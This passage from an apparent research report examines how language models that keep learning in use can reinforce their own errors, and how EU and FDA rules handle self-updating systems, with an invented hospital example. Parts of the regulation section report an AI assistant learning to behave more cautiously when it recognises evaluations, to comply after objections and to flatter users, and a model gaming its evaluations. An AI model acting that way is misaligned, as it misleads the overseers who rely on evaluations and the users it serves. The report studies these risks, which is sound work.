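Chen and colleagues report that Tent gained an average of 0.7 percentage points, because they give the four sets equal weight, so one more correct answer on AIME counts as much as 40 on CollegeMath. Over all the questions, Tent gave six fewer correct answers and ZeroSiam gave 38 more. Neither result resembles a collapse, but the runs were short, and the researchers did not use the same learning rate for every set.

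Their claim that ZeroSiam rules out the constant answer is too strong, since two predictions that gave the same constant answer would have no entropy and no disagreement. Their proof assumes that the second prediction has not collapsed.

Speech recognition gives a clearer case of entropy minimisation working on generated text. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, studied Whisper, which writes a transcript one token at a time. Each token affects those that follow, so the gradient of the entropy H has two parts:

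∇H = E[∇h(y)] + E[h(y) ∇log π(y)].

Here y is a transcript, π(y) is its probability, h(y) is the model's total uncertainty over the transcript's tokens, and E is the average over transcripts. The first part makes the model more certain of each token in the transcripts it writes. The second makes it write lower-uncertainty transcripts more often. Most earlier methods used only one part.

Suppose the first word is equally likely to be "the" or "a". After "the", the model gives all the probability to one continuation, but after "a" it splits the probability equally among four. The first part of the gradient makes one of those four continuations more likely. The second part makes "the" more likely because the words after it are easy to predict, whether or not the speaker said "the".

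For each recording, the researchers updated a small Whisper model ten times, using 16 candidate transcripts each time. They then produced a final transcript and restored the original weights. On noisy recordings, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) fell from 22.5% to 20.8%, or to 19.2% when the candidates came from beam search.

Beam search can account for much of that last figure. With one kind of noise, beam search alone lowered the error rate from 27.4% to 24.7%, and updating lowered it to 23.2%. On Polish recordings, beam search alone did better than updating. Updates also lowered the largest Whisper model's error rate on noisy speech, from 8.5% to 7.6%. But because Huang and colleagues restored the weights after every recording, a mistake in one transcript could not affect the next.

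### An agent that trains on its own actions

An agent that trains on its own actions can reinforce its mistakes within a single task. Suppose an agent looking for a mug opens the same empty drawer three times. If it trains on its latest action, it becomes more likely to open the drawer again.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, tested this kind of loop with models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The agents did simulated household tasks in up to 50 steps, or repaired software with up to 150 calls to the model. Every five steps, an agent trained on its latest reasoning and action, its latest observation, or a summary of its progress. Its weights returned to their original values before the next task.

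To weaken the loop, the researchers gave repeated text less influence. Each token had the weight

max(0.05, 1 / (1 + f)),

where f is the number of times that earlier updates in the same task had contained the three-token sequence around it. If a token belongs to more than one such sequence, the most frequent one counts. A phrase that has appeared four times therefore has a weight of 0.2, while the name of a newly found object has a weight of 1.

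Without updates, Qwen3.5-9B completed 50.7% of the household tasks. Training on its own text raised this to 53.1%, and giving repeats less weight raised it to 55.7%. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 22.4%, 22.1% and 24.3%. The differences are small compared with standard errors of one to two points, but giving repeats less weight helped in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of training text. On software repairs, the 27-billion-parameter model improved from 57.8% without updates to 62.7% when repeats were given less weight.

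The agents' failures are consistent with a self-reinforcing loop. In failed household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's training text became repetitive early and stayed that way. Ordinary updates also moved the model's output probabilities far from the original model's. A standard measure of the difference exceeded 2.0 with ordinary updates but stayed below 0.5 with the reduced weights. These results do not prove that the updates caused the failures, because an agent stuck for some other reason will also repeat itself.

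Training on observations did not avoid the problem. The simulator writes the observations, but the agent's actions determine which ones it receives. If the agent keeps opening an empty drawer, it keeps reading that the drawer is empty. For Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary updates on observations barely helped, reaching 51.0%, while updates with reduced weights reached 55.5%.

### When measured results decide the reward

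A model can write its own training text without deciding whether that text is good. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that works this way. Given a passage, the model writes a list of statements that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on the list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The lists that lead to the best answers become examples of how to write future lists.

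This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned from rewards. That test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could solve with suitable training.

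SEAL's rewards come from correct answers, so they contain an outside signal. If the model writes a false statement about the passage, training on it should lower the score on any question the statement affects. A false statement about something the questions don't cover could still go undetected.

As the updates accumulated, SEAL's performance on earlier tasks gradually declined. This is forgetting rather than self-reinforcing error. The reward measured only what the model had learned from the current passage, so overwriting what it had learned from earlier passages did not lower the reward.

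*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone, raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT, which uses the model from the previous stage as a teacher for the next one, was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

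Another test used facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Methods like SDFT struggled to replace the outdated facts, so an anchor that preserves what a model knows can also preserve its mistakes. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewarded answers matching the known ones, adapted best but was sensitive to noisy rewards.

### Which classifier findings carry over?

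The evidence supports the finding that raising confidence can amplify errors. In Liu and colleagues' question-answering experiments, training only on confident predictions worked worse than training on all of them, because changes in the text had made the model confidently wrong. As with classifiers, the effect depends on how accurate the model's first predictions are. Whisper already got most words right, and raising its confidence usually improved its transcripts.

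Small biases also grow in language models, but instead of drifting towards one class as a classifier does, an agent can repeat an action and a text generator can repeat a phrase. The model that answered 0 to every question behaved more like a classifier. Entropy minimisation does not always encourage repetition. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the updates corrected a transcript that was stuck repeating the number 5. The recording provided evidence of what the speaker had said, and a model writing freely would have no such evidence.

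Some failures appear only in long runs, at least in small language models. In the question-answering tests, CoTTA was 3.5 points below the unadapted model over 7 tasks and 26.8 points below it over 11. The longer sequences also contained different tasks, so length may not explain the whole decline. He et al. found a similar pattern in majority-vote training, where performance improved early and then collapsed. The question is still open for larger models that update while in use, as the table shows.

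| Experiment | Parameters | Longest run without a full reset |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, question answering | About 270 million | 11 tasks |
| Huang and colleagues, speech | About 40 million to 1.5 billion | 20 updates on one recording |
| Chen and colleagues, maths | 8 billion | 1,200 questions |
| Wang and colleagues, agents | 4 to 27 billion | One task, with about 10 to 30 updates |

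The image streams in *RDumb* lasted more than 100,000 batches. An agent that performs well after ten updates could still fail long before it had been updated that many times.

Resets help too, but the evidence for large models is indirect. Partial resets raised CTTA-T's average score by 8.2 points. CoTTA also resets a few parameters, but in the student instead of the teacher, and it still failed. Liu and colleagues think its resets overwrote parameters the model needed. The experiments with agents and speech used a full reset after every task or recording, so they don't show how often to reset a model that keeps learning.

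The evidence does not support balancing predicted classes as a general remedy for text. SoTTA, which trains on a balanced selection of predicted classes, did much worse than the unadapted model in question answering. It also fell behind on a stream of reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. SoTTA matched the unadapted model's 92% accuracy on English reviews near the start, but was 8 points worse on the Japanese reviews and 7 points worse on the Russian reviews at the end. This evidence comes from one method in a few tests, and SCALAR, which controls the class shares more directly, has not been tested on text.

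### Class lists and signal statistics

Open-ended text has no fixed list of classes to balance. An image classifier with 1,000 classes can aim to predict each one equally often if the incoming images are evenly spread across them. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, but using every token equally often would produce nonsense, because "the" is far more common than "giraffe" in ordinary English. Counting complete answers is no easier, because "twelve" and "12" are the same answer, and two long essays might differ in every sentence yet make the same mistake.

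Multiple-choice questions do provide a fixed list of answers, but the model would not learn from balancing them which one is correct. For open-ended text, reducing the weight of repeated phrases is a closer equivalent to balancing. It has the same weakness, because a model can express a false belief in many ways.

Recalculating signal statistics has no close counterpart in language models either. It works for image classifiers that store the average and spread of their signals from training and can replace them with values from the current batch. Language models usually normalise each token's signals using only that token's values, so they have no stored averages to replace. They therefore lack the safest part of classifier adaptation, which helped even on the long image streams.

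### The case against transfer

Large language models usually start with more knowledge than the classifiers did, so their own answers can be better training data. Extra training reduced the loss that CoTTA caused in XLM-RoBERTa-Base over 11 tasks from 26.8 points to 4.4. There is also some evidence from images. When noisy images arrived one class at a time, Tent raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 8.1% to 22.9% but lowered that of a smaller one from 1.8% to 0.3%. Starting accuracy is not the only factor, though, because a different kind of network started at 18.6% and fell to 2.9%.

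A strong model may also have less need to adapt. In the question-answering tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.3% with frozen weights, while CTTA-T averaged 57.6% across its two starting models. This supports leaving a strong model frozen, but it doesn't show that the model could safely train on its own answers.

Language models can also receive much richer feedback than an image classifier, which may have only an unlabeled photograph of a deer in fog. A coding agent can read an error message, run a test or ask the user what went wrong. Even without a reward, every word in a new document is a correct target for the model to predict. A developer can use such evidence, as SEAL does with its questions, to correct the model's outputs instead of making it more confident in them.

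### The case for transfer

Extra knowledge does not help if the update stops the model from using it. The model that answered 0 to every science question could still work out solutions, but its reward favoured agreement. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes at first, but an update based only on the model's own answers provides no independent way to find the remaining mistakes.

Even rich feedback can depend on the model's own behavior. An agent sees only what is in the drawers it chooses to open, and a chatbot's flattery affects the ratings it receives. Programs can check a calculation or run a test, but many tasks people give language models have no quick and complete check. A developer who relies on outside checks for code could still have a self-reinforcing loop in advice or essays, because the same weights produce all three.

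The classifier results are most likely to transfer when the model's own output is its only training target, and least likely to when independent evidence covers the answers it gets wrong. Between these extremes, the classifier experiments give good reason to expect some of the same failures, but we can't tell from them how soon a large language model would fail. A direct test would update such a model thousands of times without a reset and compare it throughout with a frozen copy on fresh tasks. Cursor's Composer comes close to this in practice, but the published evidence that it improves comes mainly from the same kind of user responses that supply its reward.

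## What do rules for AI require of systems that keep learning?

A safety evaluation applies to the version of a system that the evaluators tested. Users of a frozen system get that version until the developer releases another, but users of a system that keeps learning may soon be using a version that no evaluator has seen.

In an essay from January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to comply when users object. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions used in evaluations and behave more cautiously in response.

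The essay offers no data for these scenarios. The closest evidence comes from systems that changed in other ways. SE-Agent refused far fewer malicious requests after storing strategies from harmless work, but its weights stayed fixed. GPT-4o became sycophantic after a single update, which OpenAI had tested before release. By the essay's own account, learning like CodeBot's has not yet reached frontier models at scale.

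It also argues that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and deploying it. That is only partly true of the AI Act, which has several provisions for systems that continue to learn.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that use AI and systems for purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15(4) says its developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect its later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops. A clear example is a lending model that retrains only on people who were given loans.

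Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read this rule as applying only to models that keep updating their parameters. A frozen model can also change the behaviour of the people it makes predictions about, which may make it less accurate. Nolte et al. think its developer may still have to address this feedback loop under Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life.

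The Act does not define "consistent". Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance, so that a measure such as accuracy changes little over time. A system that had settled on a wrong answer would be very consistent by that standard.

It is also debatable whether an agent that changes only its notes "continues to learn". Its parameters stay fixed, so on Nolte and colleagues' reading it would fall outside the rule. But Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and an agent that follows its own notes arguably does that.

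The larger gap concerns general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which are high-risk only if someone adapts them to a high-risk purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that these systems generally have no initial assessment to compare later versions with. Article 15(4) would not normally cover a chatbot that learned to flatter its users.

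### Changes planned in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

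Systems that keep learning have an exemption. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. One assessment can therefore cover a range of future versions. CERRE notes that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and that providers can choose strategically how widely to draw those limits.

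A planned change to one AI system can still cause problems in another that depends on it. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, one company's model scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's model uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first company retrains its model as planned, and the scores for elderly patients become more accurate. But the second company validated its alarm on the old scores, so the alarm may now work less well even though nobody has changed it.

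Monitoring after sale is meant to catch such problems. Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems so that they can correct faults. The European Commission's *Recital 155* cites systems that continue to learn as one reason for this duty, and adds that monitoring should cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

### When the EU rules apply

Article 15(4) does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards companies need in order to comply were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

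Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For a self-updating system, it may be unclear when months of learning add up to a significant change in design. A company that released a model in July 2028 and retrained it every month would have a reason to argue that the retraining never amounted to such a change.

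Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes a second difficulty for medical devices. The EU's separate regulation on medical devices has no exemption for planned learning. A manufacturer must report any change that may affect safety or performance to its notified body, the organisation that certifies the device. EU advisory groups have recommended treating planned changes as exempt here too, but their guidance isn't binding, and a notified body that followed it might later face claims that it should have checked the change. The regulation also requires software to be repeatable, which no learning system can be if repeatable means always giving the same output for the same input.

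### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets the makers of medical software plan changes in advance. Its current guidance, summarised in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts:

1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
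3. an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan when the company applies to sell the device. The company can then make the changes the plan describes without applying again for each one.

A 2024 draft on medical devices in general used the same three parts and explains more fully what the agency expects. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), manufacturers should list every intended change with the reason for it, and set the test criteria beforehand. If there are several changes, a table should show which tests apply to each. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* adds that a plan should contain only a few specific changes, all of which the manufacturer can verify and validate. For example, "Retrain the same model every month on new records of the same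 kind, and release it only if it passes these tests" is closer to what the draft describes than "Improve the model as new data arrive", which would probably be too vague.

None of this shows that the FDA has authorised a device to update itself continuously without a person approving each version. Monthly releases fit such a plan more easily than a model that learns from every patient, because each of that model's updates would have to pass its tests automatically before taking effect.

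### A hospital model retrained every month

In an invented example, a company sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient's risk of sudden deterioration reaches 20%. In one group of patients, 30% deteriorate if staff get no warning. When staff are warned, they check on these patients more often, and 12% deteriorate. Every month the company retrains the model on the last 12 months of records, and the model uses the group's average rate in those records as its prediction.

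| Month | Predicted risk | Warning | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 12% |
| 4 | 25.5% | Yes | 12% |
| 7 | 21% | Yes | 12% |
| 8 | 19.5% | No | 30% |
| 13 | 19.5% | No | 30% |
| 14 | 21% | Yes | 12% |

The warnings work, so the patients look safer in the records, and after seven updates the model stops warning about them. It takes six months of records for the model to start warning about them again. If the hospital treats 100 such patients a month, 108 more deteriorate in that time than would have with warnings.

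Suppose the company releases a new version only if it predicts the latest month's outcomes better than the old one. All seven updates pass this test, including the one in month 7 that ends the warnings. In that month, 12% of the patients deteriorated, and the new prediction of 19.5% is closer to that than the old one of 21%.

The table shows how the two regimes would treat this model, assuming that it counts as a medical device in both places.

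| | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Exempt from a new assessment if the provider planned, assessed and documented it | Needs no new application if the plan covers it |
| Testing a new version | It must still meet the Act's requirements, including accuracy | It must pass the tests set out in the plan |
| Effect of warnings on later data | The provider must reduce the risk and take measures against the loop | The company should consider it when assessing impact |
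| After release | The provider must monitor the system in use | A change outside the plan may need a new application |

The EU's rule is clearer for this case because Article 15(4) addresses the loop directly. But it concerns "possibly biased" outputs, and the company could argue that its predictions match accurate hospital records. The predictions are biased only as estimates of what would happen without a warning. Under either regime, the result depends on whether the people planning the tests think of that distinction.

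The most useful record would show whether each patient had a warning and what the staff then did. With it, the company could separate the 12% from the 30% instead of averaging them. Neither Article 15(4) nor the FDA's three-part outline specifies such a record.

As long as the model warns about everyone in the group, even good records can't show whether the figure is still 30%, because no current patients show what happens without a warning. The jump in month 8 also might not attract attention. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, the hospital's overall rate of deterioration rises by only 0.9 percentage points, and staff might assume that sicker patients had arrived.

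### Drift limits, update logs and renewed evaluation

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several new requirements, none of which it considers fully developed. One would limit how far a deployed model may change from the version evaluators tested, and require a new evaluation if it changes more.

It matters whether a limit on change is measured from the previous version or the original one. In the hospital example, no single update changes the prediction by more than 1.5 points, so a limit of 2 points per update would never take effect. A limit of 5 points from the original version would take effect in month 5, when the prediction falls to 24%, three months before the warnings stop.

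The main objection to drift limits is that the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. The update that ended the warnings was as small as the six before it, while a valuable improvement might move the predictions by 10 points. Comparing image classifiers with their originals had the same weakness. Drift limits also don't address a frozen model that changes the world around it.

Update logs would record what a model had learned in use, which would help investigators work out after an incident whether a harmful behaviour came from the original training or from later learning. But a complete and accurate log may not reveal the fault. The hospital model's log would show seven updates, each based on true outcomes. To find the fault, an investigator would also need to know how the model's earlier warnings had affected those outcomes.

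The third proposal is to evaluate the system again while it is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes continuous certification, in which regulators can see a model's behaviour in real time. It would also require evaluation reports to include how long they remain valid. But it warns that a model which learns from everything it encounters will also learn from the evaluations, and may become better at passing them without becoming safer. Developers can keep test cases out of the training data, but that is harder if the tests look like ordinary use and reach the model through the same channel. For the hospital model, an evaluation based on the same records would simply reach the same wrong conclusion every time.

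CERRE suggests a more modest periodic review of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It wants routine updates to remain exempt and warns that even this review would add to the compliance burden. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, gave its project support or input, but the concern is reasonable for a small company that updates its product every month.

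For the hospital model, a review of the accumulated changes is still the most promising of these ideas, if the reviewers compare patients with and without warnings. Its timing would matter a great deal, because a review at the end of the first year would come after 90 avoidable deteriorations and five months without warnings. The 5-point drift limit would have prompted a review before the warnings stopped.
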